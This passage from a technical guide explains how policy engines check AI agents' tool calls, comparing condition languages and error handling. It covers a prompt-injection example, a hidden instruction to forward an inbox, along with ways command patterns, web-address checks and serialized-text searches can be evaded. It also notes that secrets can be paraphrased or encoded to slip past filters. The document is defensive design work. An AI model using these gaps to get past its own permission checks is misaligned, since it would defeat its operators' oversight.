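A customer asks for 250 dollars for a damaged lamp, with no earlier refunds on the order. `anyOf` tests the sum first, and that test fails because 250 is more than 100. `anyOf` then evaluates `allOf`. The goods arrived damaged, so the first `equals` is true. The account isn't under review, so the second `equals` is false and the `not` around it is true. Both parts of `allOf` hold, so `anyOf` holds too, and the rule doesn't deny the refund.

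This evaluator throws an error for an unknown condition type, while Firefox's returns false. Returning false is safe in Firefox because a failed condition always leads to a denial, but here `not` would turn that false into true. If the policy author misspelled the inner `equals` as `equal`, accounts under review would then get large refunds for damaged goods. Returning false would also be unsafe in a trigger rule, even without `not`, because the rule denies only when its condition is true.

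The code that calls `holds` has to catch the error and deny the tool call. The sample also throws an error when a value is missing, which is one of several ways to handle that case. `anyOf` stops at the first condition that holds, so the evaluator might not reach a misspelled type for months. The loader's check for unknown types should therefore cover nested conditions too.

### Why the evaluator always finishes

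The function `holds` calls itself, but it always stops because each call receives a smaller piece of the condition than the call that made it. The pieces eventually run out, since a JSON file has finite length and an object in it can't contain itself.

The same reasoning limits the number of calls. Let `T(c)` be the number of times `holds` runs for a condition `c` with the nested conditions `c1` to `ck`:

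```text
T(c)  <=  1 + T(c1) + T(c2) + ... + T(ck)
```

For `equals` and `sumAtMost`, which have no nested conditions, `T(c)` is 1. Adding up the terms shows that `holds` runs at most once for each condition in the tree. The example has six conditions, and the request for the damaged lamp takes six calls to `holds`. A 60-dollar refund takes two, because `anyOf` stops after `sumAtMost`.

Each call also does an amount of work at most proportional to the length of the rule. The loop in `read` runs once for each part of a path, and the loop in `sumAtMost` runs once for each path in the rule. Comparing text takes at most about as many steps as the expected text has characters. A huge customer message elsewhere in the context doesn't slow the evaluator down, because no path in the rule leads to it.

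An operator that checks every item in a list, such as `allUrlsIn`, makes evaluation time depend on the input as well as the rule. If the condition for each item doesn't loop over a list itself, the time is at most roughly proportional to the size of the rule multiplied by the size of the input. If one list operator is nested inside another, a list of 1,000 items can require a million tests. The evaluator still finishes, but the loader should limit this nesting and the host should limit the length of lists. Text patterns need their own limits because some pattern matchers can take exponentially long on certain inputs.

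The condition and the input must be plain data, preferably straight from a JSON parser, because a JavaScript object built in other ways may contain itself or run code when the engine reads one of its fields. The loader should also limit nesting depth, for example to 20 levels, because thousands of nested `not` conditions could overflow the call stack and end the evaluation with an error.

### Choosing a condition language

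A fixed list of operators is enough for most single applications. If the list keeps growing, its maintainers are gradually inventing a policy language and may do better to adopt one that others have already tested.

The table compares the main options. JSON Schema is a standard format for describing valid JSON data, while Common Expression Language (CEL), Cedar and Rego are languages with their own syntax.

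| Option | What a condition can express | Does it always finish? | Can it have side effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed JSON operators | Only the tests in the engine | Yes, if every operator does | No, if no operator does |
| JSON Schema | Types, ranges, patterns and combinations of these, but no sums | Yes, if schemas can't refer to themselves | Only if the validator downloads other schemas |
| CEL | Arithmetic, comparisons between fields, tests on lists | Yes | Only through functions the host adds |
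| Cedar | Comparisons, whole-number arithmetic, groups and sets | Yes, with a proof for its model | No |
| Rego | Searches and totals over any structured data | Yes, but it may have to wait for a network reply | Yes, unless the operator disables network functions |
| Functions in the host language | Anything | No guarantee | Yes |

### JSON Schema and Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use JSON Schema for rules about tool calls. Model providers already use JSON for tool calls, so the rules can build on existing validators. A schema for small refunds might look like this:

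```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "amount": {
      "type": "number",
      "minimum": 0,
      "maximum": 100
    }
  },
  "required": ["amount"]
}
```

The schema needs `"type": "number"` because `maximum` in JSON Schema applies only to numbers, so the string `"10000"` would otherwise be valid. It also needs `required`, or a call with no amount would be valid.

A rule in Progent allows or forbids one tool, subject to conditions on its arguments. The conditions can use "and", "or", "not", comparisons, list lengths, membership and text patterns. Each rule can specify whether, after a denial, the agent stops, the user decides, or the model gets an error message. Progent checks forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

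The conditions can refer only to the call's own arguments, so they can't read the total of earlier refunds. Shi and colleagues update the policy during the task to handle changing facts. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes revisions as the agent learns more.

In their example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, the model proposes limiting posts to that recipient. One of the messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to another address, which could lead the model to propose a rule that allows `send_email`.

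Progent doesn't rely on the model to recognize the attack. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, to compare the old policy with the new one. An update counts as a narrowing if it meets this condition:

```text
for every call c:
    if the new policy allows c, then the old policy allows c
```

For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that the new policy would accept and the old one would refuse. If none exist for any tool, Progent applies the update automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions. For example, limiting the Slack recipient to `alice` is a narrowing, while adding `send_email` is an expansion. Requiring approval protects the user only if whoever approves expansions reviews them carefully, and Progent can also be set to approve them all automatically.

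Organizations can add fixed rules that Progent checks before the task's rules. The task's rules can't unblock a call that the fixed rules forbid. They also can't block a call that the fixed rules allow, because Progent lets it through without checking the task's rules.

JSON Schema can also be used to check web requests. Imbue's *Fine-grained HTTP permissions for AI agents* describes Latchkey, a tool that checks an agent's requests against schemas supplied by the user. One example lets an agent create notes in a note-taking app but not read existing ones. Imbue presents these checks mainly as protection against accidents and recommends a gateway and isolated sandboxes for agents that may be malicious.

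JSON Schema works well when rules depend only on the contents of a single call. The loader should reject references to schemas at URLs, because some validators download those schemas during the check.

### CEL, Cedar and Rego

In CEL, the refund limit fits on one line:

```json
"condition": "action.params.amount + context.refundedOnOrder <= 100.0"
```

This looks like the string for `eval` at the start of the section, but a CEL parser converts it into a tree, and the evaluator carries out only CEL's own operations and any functions that the host has added. Google's *Common Expression Language* explains that CEL runs in linear time, can't change data and deliberately isn't Turing-complete, so it can't express every possible computation. Nesting operations on lists can increase the amount of computation exponentially, but an application can limit the nesting or disable these operations.

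Google's *CEL-Go Codelab* recommends CEL for expressions that run often and change rarely, such as a policy that a service checks on every request. The engine should parse each expression into a tree when it loads the policy; evaluating the tree then takes nanoseconds to microseconds. CEL is worth adding when a JSON policy needs arithmetic or comparisons between fields, because it can replace each rule's condition without changing the rest of the format.

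Cedar replaces the whole rule format, but it comes with much stronger evidence that it works correctly. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe proving that every function in their Lean model terminates. While writing the proof, they discovered that their validator could run forever in some cases, a bug they thought would have been hard to find by testing. They also proved that a rule accepted by the validator never causes a type error, provided that requests fit the schema used for validation. The validator can therefore catch a misspelled field that would otherwise make Cedar ignore a `forbid` rule.

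Disselkoen and colleagues also built a compiler that turns Cedar rules into formulas for an SMT solver. A reviewer can use it to prove that two versions of a policy allow the same requests, or to find a request that they treat differently.

A policy language like Cedar takes much more code than a list of operators. Cedar's parser, evaluator, authorizer and validator came to about 15,700 lines of production code, while Mozilla's condition evaluator is a single short file. Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs in Cedar, and random testing found 21 more. Cedar makes the most sense for a company where many people edit the rules and reviewers need to know exactly what each change permits, but it would be excessive for a browser with one rule.

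Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine. *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* shows how to use Rego with AI SDK, a TypeScript toolkit for AI applications. Each Rego rule can read the full history of messages and tool calls, so it can add up spending over a conversation or deny a second irreversible action. The host wouldn't need extra code to add up earlier refunds in the same conversation, but it would need some to include refunds from other conversations.

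Open Policy Agent's *rego_recursion_error* explains that Rego has no `while` loops and doesn't let rules refer back to themselves, so that evaluation always terminates. But a rule can call `http.send`, which contacts a server during evaluation. A carelessly written rule could send a customer's details to an outside service, and the same tool call could get a different decision if the server's response changes. An operator can disable such functions with a compiler setting. Open Policy Agent's *rego_type_error* notes that OPA's public test site disables `http.send` for security reasons.

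Rego is most useful to a company that already runs OPA for its other systems, or whose rules depend on call history and outside data. Microsoft's draft also lets an engine evaluate Rego or Cedar rules, but only when no rule in the JSON or YAML policy matches. A broad allow rule in that policy would therefore prevent a call from being checked against a stricter Cedar rule.

### Functions in the host language

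ai-tool-guard's *Policy* describes a TypeScript library in which a condition is an ordinary function that receives the tool call and returns true or false. It can query a database or wait for a reply from another service. Claude Code has a related feature called hooks, which are user-written programs that it runs before a tool call. A hook receives the call as JSON and can block it.

Developers can write these functions without learning a new language and debug them with their existing debuggers. But no general tool can determine what the functions allow, or even whether they finish. A function that waits for a reply that never comes can leave the agent stuck, so the engine needs a time limit. Side effects are also easy to overlook. ai-tool-guard can test a policy on recorded calls without running any tools, but it still runs the conditions. If a condition reduces a customer's remaining refund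 allowance, the test reduces it too, unless the function checks whether it is running in a test.

Host functions suit a small program whose developers write all the rules. A larger project can keep most of the benefit by naming each function and adding it to the fixed list, as the sample evaluator does with `sumAtMost`. Programmers can make the function as complicated as they want, but a rule's author can choose only its paths and limit.

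## Matching text, commands and web addresses in arguments

Fixed operators work well for amounts and yes-or-no values, but many tool arguments are free text, such as a search query, a shell command or a web address. Engines usually test these with a regular expression, a text pattern in which `a+`, for example, means "one or more a's". Some patterns take so long to evaluate that the engine stalls. Patterns also check only how an argument is written, not what it will make the tool do.

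### How a short text can stall the engine

Many programming languages match patterns by backtracking. The matcher tries one way of fitting the text to the pattern, and if that fails, it returns to its last choice and tries another. This is fast for most patterns. The standard example of a slow one is `^(a+)+$`, where `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the text, `a+` matches one or more a's, and the outer `+` lets that group repeat.

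The text `aaaab` can't match because of the final b. But a backtracking matcher reports the failure only after it has tried every way of dividing the four a's into groups:

```text
aaaa      aaa|a     aa|aa     a|aaa
aa|a|a    a|aa|a    a|a|aa    a|a|a|a
```

A row of `n` letters has `n - 1` gaps, and each gap either separates two groups or doesn't, so the number of divisions is:

```text
splits(n)   =  2^(n-1)
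splits(4)   =  8
splits(30)  =  536,870,912
```

At 100 million attempts per second, 30 letters would take about five seconds and 40 letters about an hour and a half. The matcher also tries groups that stop before the last a, which roughly doubles the total. *Regular expression Denial of Service*, a page from the security nonprofit OWASP, therefore gives 16 paths for 4 letters and 65,536 for 16.

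`^(a+)+$` is an artificial example, but useful patterns can have the same structure. OWASP lists one for email addresses from an online pattern library and another for Java class names from its own collection. Someone who copies a pattern from a website into a rule may copy this flaw too. GCVE, a vulnerability database, lists a recent case in which a Markdown parser spent about six seconds on a 58-byte document.

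In *SoK*, a review of 35 papers on regular expression denial of service, Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2024) write that an attack needs a backtracking matcher, a vulnerable pattern and input that the attacker controls. Attackers can often control the input to an agent's policy engine, because a web page can influence what the model writes in a tool call. However, the review found that almost no studies had tested such attacks against real systems, and that many mainstream matchers now have defenses. Slow patterns have also caused outages without an attacker, including at Stack Overflow in 2016 and Cloudflare in 2019.

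### Keeping patterns fast

The most reliable remedy is a matcher that takes linear time. It reads the text once and keeps a set of all the positions in the pattern that it could have reached, instead of trying one path after another. For `^(a+)+$`, that set stays the same size after every a, so 30 a's followed by a b take 31 steps. Such matchers support fewer features. Most can't handle backreferences, for example, which require a later part of the text to repeat an earlier part, but policies rarely need them. A team should still check what its matcher guarantees, since Bhuiyan and colleagues found that the defenses in major matchers don't always make matching time linear.

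Limiting the length of the input doesn't protect against `^(a+)+$`, which can stall a backtracking matcher on only a few dozen letters. It works better for patterns whose running time grows with the square of the length, such as the one for email addresses in Mozilla's authorship guide. On a long text like `a.a.a.a` with no @ sign, the matcher can start at nearly every character and scan to the end each time. That takes about 50 million steps forward for 10,000 characters and 500 billion for a million. Even a moderate limit can leave room for an attack. A 2026 entry in GCVE describes how a header of about 8 kilobytes could block a file-upload library for seconds.

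An engine that limits how many characters it matches has to refuse any argument over the limit. If it tests only the first 10,000 characters but the tool uses the whole argument, an attacker can put the forbidden text after the cutoff.

A time limit is harder to add in JavaScript, because a running match blocks its thread, so a timer on that thread can't stop it. The engine would have to run the match in a separate worker or process and deny the call if the match doesn't finish in time.

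The engine should also compile each pattern when it loads the policy. Microsoft's draft recommends this and requires engines to reject an invalid pattern at that point. In the spring 2026 source, Mozilla's evaluator sets no limit on the input's length and compiles the pattern again for every check. A pattern with a missing bracket loads without an error, and the mistake appears only when a call reaches the condition, which then fails and denies the call.

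A pattern can compile and still match the wrong text. JSON and regular expressions both use the backslash, so an author has to write `\\b` in the policy file to get `\b`, which marks the edge of a word. With a single backslash, `"\bsecret\b"` is still valid JSON, but it matches the word "secret" only between two backspace characters, so a rule meant to keep that word out of searches would miss it. The loader can detect such mistakes if each pattern is stored with a sample text that the pattern must match.

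### What a command pattern covers

Claude Code's rule `Bash(git push *)` compares a pattern with the text of a shell command. The shell then interprets that text, and the program it starts interprets its own arguments. Both steps allow many ways to write the same action, so a pattern that matches one of those ways doesn't cover the rest. Anthropic explains that a deny or ask rule covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It also calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments fragile, such as a rule meant to limit a download program to GitHub addresses.

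Such rules still catch ordinary mistakes, because a model that isn't under attack mostly writes commands in the usual form. They protect much less against a model following an attacker's instructions, since the attacker can ask for a different form.

A command with an unexpected spelling may slip past a deny pattern and run. If it fails to match an allow pattern, the worst result is an unnecessary prompt or denial, provided that the engine doesn't allow unmatched calls. Patterns are therefore safer in allow rules than in deny rules, but they still have to be narrow. Claude Code warns about an allow rule like `Bash(git * main)` because the asterisk replaces the subcommand, which determines what git does.

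Claude Code reduces the problem by splitting a compound command into its individual commands before it applies the patterns. The whole command runs without a prompt only if every part has permission, and a deny rule that matches any part blocks all of it. Claude Code follows the same principle for symbolic links, which are file names that lead to another file. An allow rule must match both the requested path and the file it leads to, while a deny rule needs to match only one of them.

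When Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it asks the user for approval instead of treating the command as read-only. It does the same for any command over 10,000 characters, the most its analysis handles. If a program can't identify the parts of a command, it can't tell whether one of them deletes files. Allowing all such commands would let attackers get around the check by making commands obscure, and denying them all would block legitimate work. A user can read the command before approving it, but approval is a weak safeguard if the user doesn't understand the command. In an unattended run, the safe choice is to deny the command because no one is there to review it.

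### Searching through serialized arguments

Firefox's `noPatternInParams` condition searches the JSON form of a call's parameters for forbidden text. One search covers every field, but the JSON text differs slightly from the text that the tool receives.

Suppose a company wants to keep the project name "Osprey" out of web searches and uses the pattern `\bOsprey\b`, which matches the name only as a whole word. The model proposes a query with two lines:

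```text
Launch plans
Osprey budget
```

After conversion, the parameters look like this:

```text
{"query":"Launch plans\nOsprey budget"}
```

JSON writes the line break as `\n`. The `n` comes directly before "Osprey", so the name no longer begins at a word boundary and the pattern doesn't match. The condition therefore holds, and the query is sent with the project name in it.

Other patterns fail for related reasons. A pattern that starts with `^` matches only at the start of the JSON text, which is a brace, so it never tests the start of the query. A search for "password" also finds fields with that name, even when they are empty. Mozilla's email pattern happens to match despite the line break, because it accepts the n from the escaped `\n` as part of the address.

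Microsoft's draft has a similar feature, a list of blocked patterns that the engine compares with the "string representation" of the arguments. The draft doesn't define that representation, and programming languages convert arguments to text differently. JavaScript's JSON encoder leaves the name "Zoë" unchanged, while Python's standard encoder turns the last letter into a numeric code by default. The same blocked pattern could therefore stop a call in one implementation and miss it in another.

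A better method is to go through the parsed arguments and test each value separately:

```js
function anyValue(value, test) {
  if (value === null) return false;
  if (typeof value !== "object") return test(String(value));
  return Object.values(value).some(v => anyValue(v, test));
}
```

With this function, the engine runs the pattern on the query itself and finds "Osprey" at the start of the second line. The function skips field names, which is fine when the tool's schema fixes them. If the model can invent field names, the engine has to test those too, since they can also carry text.

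A pattern check on free text finds only the spellings its author expected. A model can paraphrase a secret or encode it in a form the recipient can decode. Pattern checks are useful against accidental leaks, but a rule that controls where the text can go protects better against deliberate ones.

### Comparing web addresses

Web addresses can also be written in many ways, but unlike shell commands, they follow a standard that browsers already implement. The usual approach, which Firefox's ledger uses, is to normalize each address by converting it to a standard form. Mozilla's code passes the address to the browser's own parser and builds a new address from the parts it needs. If the parser rejects the address, the ledger can't contain it, and the engine denies the call.

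The table shows the result for several addresses when the ledger contains only `https://example.com/page`.

| Address in the tool call | Standard form | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| `https://EXAMPLE.com:443/page#prices` | `https://example.com/page` | Yes |
| `https://example.com/page?id=2` | `https://example.com/page?id=2` | No |
| `http://example.com/page` | `http://example.com/page` | No |
| `https://example.com./page` | `https://example.com./page` | No |
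| `file:///page` | None | No |

In the first address, 443 is the default port for `https`, so leaving it out changes nothing. The second address could lead to a different page, because many sites use the part after the question mark to select content.

A normalizer can remove too much from a web address. Tracking parameters don't change which page the server returns, as noted in Mozilla's tests from December 2025, but the browser still sends them to the server, which makes the `utm_source` trick possible. Removing the fragment is harmless because the browser never sends it. Mozilla's standard form also leaves out any user name and password in the address, which is another reason for the tool to fetch the standard form instead of the original.

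The effect of removing too little depends on the rule. The fourth address in the table has a dot after `.com` but normally leads to the same server as the address without it. Firefox treats it as a new address and denies the call, which is only a minor inconvenience for the user. But the same dot can defeat a list of forbidden hosts. Braun's *How Firefox gives special permissions to some domains* describes a bug in Chrome, which was supposed to stop extensions from adding code to certain Google pages. Chrome compared host names exactly, so adding a dot got around the block. Claude Code removes the dot from both the rule and the address before comparing them.

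### Finding the registered domain

Text comparison is a poor way to apply rules that cover a whole site. A check that the host name starts with `example.com` also accepts `example.com.evil.com`, which belongs to the owner of `evil.com`. Checking that the name ends with `example.com` instead would accept `notexample.com`.

Browsers use the registered domain instead. Mozilla's *How the publicSuffix API was created* explains that a public suffix is an ending under which people can register names, such as `.com`, `.co.uk` or `github.io`. The registered domain is the public suffix plus the label before it, so for `blog.example.com` it is `example.com`. No simple pattern can find it, because the number of labels in a public suffix varies. Taking the last two labels of every address would treat all companies under `.co.uk` as one site. Firefox contains a copy of the Public Suffix List, which records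 these endings, and extensions can use it too since version 153.

Mozilla's engine once had a function for this comparison, `areSameSite`. In the December 2025 source, it parses two addresses, looks up the registered domain of each and returns true if the domains are equal. If it can't process one of the addresses, it returns false. The spring 2026 file lacked this defense against false canonical addresses, although the file's comments still described it in Mozilla's August listing.

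The check was also fairly loose. annevk, in *[meta] Audit GetBaseDomain (eTLD+1) usage*, an entry in Mozilla's bug tracker, objects that comparing registered domains ignores whether an address uses `http` or `https`. Someone on the same network can alter a page sent over plain `http`, and the altered page could then declare an `https` address on the same site. annevk still thinks the registered domain is probably right for imposing restrictions, since a broad comparison then only blocks more. But Firefox used it to grant trust, so a page on `blog.example.com` could declare a trusted address on `shop.example.com`, even if different people run the two.

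Claude Code's rules for fetching pages are narrower by default. `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` covers only that host, and a rule needs `*.example.com` to include its subdomains. In `example.*`, the asterisk can't match a dot, so the rule matches `example.org` but not `example.evil.com`. Anthropic's claim that this keeps the wildcard from matching domains an attacker could register is only partly right, because `example.org` may belong to a stranger. Writing out the full domain avoids this risk.

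### Typed arguments before patterns

The best way to avoid these problems is often to change the tool. If an agent needs a shell only to run tests, a `run_tests` tool with a `suite` argument can replace the shell. The argument's schema lists the permitted suites, and a rule can match the value exactly. The host must then start the test program directly with that value, because inserting it into a shell command would bring back the same problems.

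Typed arguments can still have more than one spelling. Anthropic lets deny and ask rules test a named parameter, so `Agent(model:opus)` applies when Claude starts a subagent with the model "opus". The rule doesn't apply if the call uses that model's full ID or omits the model and gets a default. A tool avoids both problems if it requires the argument and accepts only one name for each option.

When an argument has to be a web address, a file path or a command, the engine should parse it and test the parts. If possible, it should use the same parser as the tool, because an attacker can exploit any text that the engine and the tool interpret differently. A path can also start leading to a different place after the check, for instance if another program replaces a file with a link. Claude Code therefore confirms that the path still leads to the same place when it opens an approved file.

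Patterns are best kept for text with no structure to parse, such as a search query. They work best when they describe the whole permitted value. For example, the Mozilla guide uses `^[a-zA-Z0-9\s]+$` for a query of letters, digits and spaces. Without the `^` and `$`, the condition would hold if any part of the query matched.

### A sandbox underneath

An agent that can run shell commands also needs a limit that doesn't depend on how it writes them. An operating-system sandbox provides one by restricting which files a program, and any program it starts, can open and which hosts they can contact. By contrast, Anthropic's deny rules for reading files cover Claude's own file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognizes, but not a script that opens the file directly.

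Claude Code connects the two layers by combining the paths and domains from its permission rules with the sandbox's own settings. When the sandbox is on, most sandboxed commands run without approval by default, even if a rule requires approval for all shell commands. A narrower rule, such as one for `git push`, still triggers a prompt. Because the sandbox's limits replace a person's review of most commands, whoever turns it on should check those limits first. Commands that the user has excluded from the sandbox are checked only by the ordinary rules.

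A sandbox can't replace rules on arguments. If a shop's agent is allowed to contact the payment service, a 60-dollar refund and a 10,000-dollar refund use the same permitted connection, so only a rule that checks the amount can block the larger one.

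## Handling missing values, errors and calls no rule covers

The engine may be unable to evaluate a rule that checks the amount of a refund because the model left out the amount, the database of earlier refunds is down, or the check itself crashed. Some calls match no rule. The engine still has to allow or deny all of these calls. It fails closed if it denies a call it can't finish evaluating, and it fails open if it allows the call.

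Whether it is cautious to return false when something goes wrong depends on the form of the rule. Many evaluators do so because false seems like the safer answer.

### One missing amount, two decisions

Suppose the shop wants to deny refunds over 1,000 dollars, and the model calls `issue_refund` with an order number but no amount. The order cost 4,000 dollars, and the tool refunds the full price when no amount is given.

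In Microsoft's draft, the limit is a trigger rule:

```json
{
  "name": "refund-cap",
  "condition": {
    "field": "amount",
    "operator": "gt",
    "value": 1000
  },
  "action": "deny"
}
```

Microsoft requires every condition on a missing field to evaluate to false. The rule therefore doesn't match, so the engine applies its default decision, "allow", and the customer gets $4,000.

A requirement rule denies a call when its condition is false. If the condition is "the amount is at most 1,000", it is false for a refund with no amount, so the rule blocks that refund.

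For any number, exactly one of the two conditions is true, so both forms of the rule make the same decision. They differ only when there is no number to compare, so tests with ordinary refunds never reveal the problem. The table shows what each form does when its condition can't be evaluated.

| | Condition returns false on error | Condition returns true on error |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement rule | Denies the call | Lets the call through |
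| Trigger rule | Lets the call through | Denies the call |

A policy author can't fix this in Microsoft's draft by adding a rule against missing amounts, because all nine operators, even "not equal", are false for a missing field. A rule that denies calls when `agent_id` is not equal to "admin" therefore lets through a call with no agent ID. The simplest fix is to make `amount` a required argument in the tool's schema and have the host reject any call that doesn't fit the schema.

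That doesn't help with facts the host looks up, such as whether an account is under fraud review. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML, gives the example of a policy that permits access unless the person is a credit risk. If the engine can't find out who is a credit risk, it may let everyone in. The person may have hidden the information with privacy settings, or an attacker may have taken the server that holds it offline.

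### What Firefox's conditions return

Firefox uses requirement rules, so returning false is safe there. But only two of Mozilla's four condition types return false for a missing value.

| Condition | Result for a missing value | Effect in a deny rule |
|---|---|---|
| `equals` | False | Denies the call |
| `matches` | False | Denies the call |
| `allUrlsIn` | True if the list of addresses is missing | Lets the call through |
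| `noPatternInParams` | True | Lets the call through |

Passing the `noPatternInParams` check makes sense when a call has no parameters, since no forbidden text can be present. But if the rule's author types `action.parms` instead of `action.params`, the evaluator finds nothing at that path and every call passes.

Mozilla's tests require `allUrlsIn` to hold for an empty list, because some tool calls don't need any addresses. The code also makes the condition hold for anything that isn't a list, so if the host supplies a single address as plain text, as in `"urls": "https://evil.com"`, it passes without a ledger lookup. If there are addresses to check but no ledger, the condition fails.

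An author could close this gap with a second condition in `block-unseen-links`:

```json
{
  "type": "matches",
  "value": "action.urls.0",
  "pattern": "^https?://"
}
```

The path `action.urls.0` leads to the first item in the list. A missing or empty list has no first item, so the condition fails and the rule denies the call. If `urls` is plain text, the path leads to its first character, "h", which doesn't fit the pattern. Mozilla would have to change its test for empty lists before adding this condition.

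Missing values have the opposite effect in match criteria. If a deny rule requires a field that the action lacks, the evaluator skips the rule. Mozilla's guide therefore advises against matching on fields that might not exist. An asterisk on its own requires a value, but `get_page_content|*` also matches an action with no tool name.

When a condition fails because of an invalid pattern or an unknown condition type, the explanation for the denial is misleading, because the decision still contains the rule's usual code and reason. If the guide's sample rule against email addresses had a broken pattern, it would deny every search it applied to and wrongly report that the parameters contained an email address. The model might then ask the user to remove an address that isn't there.

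### Empty lists

The code in Mozilla's evaluator, shortened here, shows why a Firefox deny rule with no conditions never denies a call:

```js
let failedCondition = null;
for (const condition of conditions) {
  if (!evaluateCondition(condition, action, context)) {
    failedCondition = condition;
    break;
  }
}
if (!failedCondition && policy.effect === "deny") {
  return null;
}
```

If the list of conditions is empty, the loop never runs and `failedCondition` stays `null`. The function then returns `null`, which means the rule does not block the call. Logically, "every condition holds" is true of an empty list because it has no condition to fail.

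To ban a tool completely, an author can name it under `match` and add a condition that can't hold, such as an `equals` test that the tool's name is "none". In an engine with trigger rules, which deny a call when all their conditions hold, an empty list of conditions would have the opposite effect, and the rule would deny every call it applied to. Anyone who converts rules from one form to the other should check for empty lists.

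Microsoft's draft has a similar trap: an empty list of allowed tools permits every tool. An administrator who removed tools from the list one at a time during an incident would allow every tool by removing the last one. Setting the maximum number of tool calls to 0 blocks every call.

### A third value for errors

An engine could return false on errors in requirement rules and true in trigger rules. This stops working once conditions can contain `not`, which reverses the value chosen for safety. A more general repair is to let a condition return a third value, "error", and to pass it up through the surrounding conditions:

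- `not` returns an error if the condition inside it does.
- `allOf` is false if any part is false. Otherwise, it returns an error if any part does.
- `anyOf` is true if any part is true. Otherwise, it returns an error if any part does.

This is Kleene's three-valued logic. Here an error counts as an unknown answer. If one part of an `allOf` is false, the `allOf` is false whatever the unknown answer would have been, so the engine can ignore the error.

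The following function adds the third value to the small evaluator `holds`, which throws an error when a value is missing or a condition type is unknown:

```js
function outcome(cond, input) {
  if (cond.type === "not") {
    const r = outcome(cond.condition, input);
    return r === "error" ? "error" : !r;
  }
  if (cond.type === "allOf" || cond.type === "anyOf") {
    const decisive = cond.type === "anyOf";
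    const results = cond.conditions.map(c => outcome(c, input));
    if (results.includes(decisive)) return decisive;
    return results.includes("error") ? "error" : !decisive;
  }
  try {
    return holds(cond, input);
  } catch {
    return "error";
  }
}
```

The engine then treats an error as a denial in a deny rule and as no permission in an allow rule:

| Rule | Condition is true | Condition is false | Condition returns an error |
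|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement rule that denies | No denial | Deny | Deny |
| Trigger rule that denies | Deny | No denial | Deny |
| Rule that allows | Permit | No permission | No permission |

The code that applies this table must compare results exactly. In JavaScript, the string "error" counts as true, so `if (outcome(...))` in an allow rule would permit the call.

The refund rule permits refunds of up to 100 dollars, and larger ones if the goods arrived damaged and the account isn't under review. If the service that supplies the account's status is down, the outage blocks only the refunds that depend on that status. For a 250-dollar refund on a damaged lamp, the amount test is false and the status test returns an error. `not` and `allOf` pass the error up, so `anyOf` has no true part and the rule denies the refund. For a 60-dollar refund on the same lamp, the amount test is true, so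 `anyOf` is true and the refund goes through.

The original evaluator would make the same decisions, but only because the sum test comes first in the list. If the test for damaged goods came first, the missing status would throw an error before the evaluator reached the sum, and the host would deny the 60-dollar refund too. Throwing an error is still safe in an engine where rules can only deny. With allow rules, an error in one rule would also block a call that another rule permits.

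### How XACML handles errors

XACML had a third value for conditions long before AI agents. In version 3.0, OASIS calls it "Indeterminate" and lists causes such as missing attributes, network errors and division by zero. If a deny rule fails, XACML also records that the result could have been a denial, and if a permit rule fails, that it could have been a permission.

A contributor to OASIS's XACML mailing list ranked the results under "deny-overrides" from weakest to strongest:

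```text
error in a permit rule  <  permit  <  error in a deny rule  <  deny
```

The strongest result among the rules determines the outcome. If one permit rule allows the call and another fails, the permission stands, since a second permission would have changed nothing. A failed deny rule outweighs any permission, because it might have blocked the call if it had worked.

In XACML 2.0, deny-overrides never returned an error, according to another message on OASIS's list. In version 3.0 it can, so the enforcement point needs a way to handle errors. A "deny-biased" enforcement point blocks everything except a clear permission, and a "permit-biased" one lets through everything except a clear denial. Tracking failed deny rules therefore has no effect if the enforcement point is permit-biased. The choice between the two matters just as much for an AI agent's host.

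XACML also lets the policy author decide whether a missing value is an error. Each reference to an attribute has a setting called `MustBePresent`, which is off by default. With it off, a missing attribute counts as an empty collection and a match against it is false, so a deny rule that matches on the attribute doesn't apply, as in Microsoft's draft. With it on, a missing attribute produces "Indeterminate" instead.

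An engine can also name the missing attributes in its response, so the enforcement point can look them up and resubmit the request. For the refund rule, this would let the host fetch an account's status only when a decision depends on it. OASIS allows engines to withhold the names for security reasons, since they reveal part of the policy.

### Engines that skip a broken rule

An engine can also skip any rule that causes an error. The June 2026 version of SecureAuth's *Policies* says that its gateway skips rules with invalid conditions, and describes this as failing closed. Skipping an allow rule does fail closed, because it grants nothing, but skipping a deny rule removes a protection, and a later allow rule may then let the call through.

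In July, SecureAuth wrote that only allow rules are skipped on error, while deny rules still deny. The June page already included the same statement about deny rules further down, so the July version may only correct the June summary, with no change in the gateway's behavior.

Denying on error can block harmless calls when a rule covers many tools. Suppose a deny rule for all tools tests whether the argument `base` is "main". Most tools have no such argument, so the condition causes an error and the gateway denies even a weather lookup. SecureAuth's editor helps by showing how many of the tools a rule covers have the argument, for example three out of seven.

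Policy writers can avoid such errors by first testing whether the field exists, but then they have to choose the result for a missing field themselves. One of SecureAuth's examples protects a project's main branch with a condition that holds if the call names no branch or a branch other than main. In an allow rule, this condition permits a call that names no branch. If the tool writes to the main branch by default, the agent can change the branch the rule was supposed to protect.

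Because Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, one faulty rule can't block every request. The drawback appears when the refund limit is a `forbid` rule beside a general permission:

```text
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 1000 };
```

If the request has no amount, evaluating the `forbid` causes an error, so Cedar ignores that rule and the `permit` allows the refund. Cedar's default denial doesn't block the refund, because it applies only when no `permit` matches the call.

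Cedar's validator reduces the risk. If the request schema makes `amount` a required number, the rule can't fail on a request that fits the schema, but the host still has to check that each request fits. If `amount` is optional, the validator rejects the rule until its author adds a test that `amount` exists.

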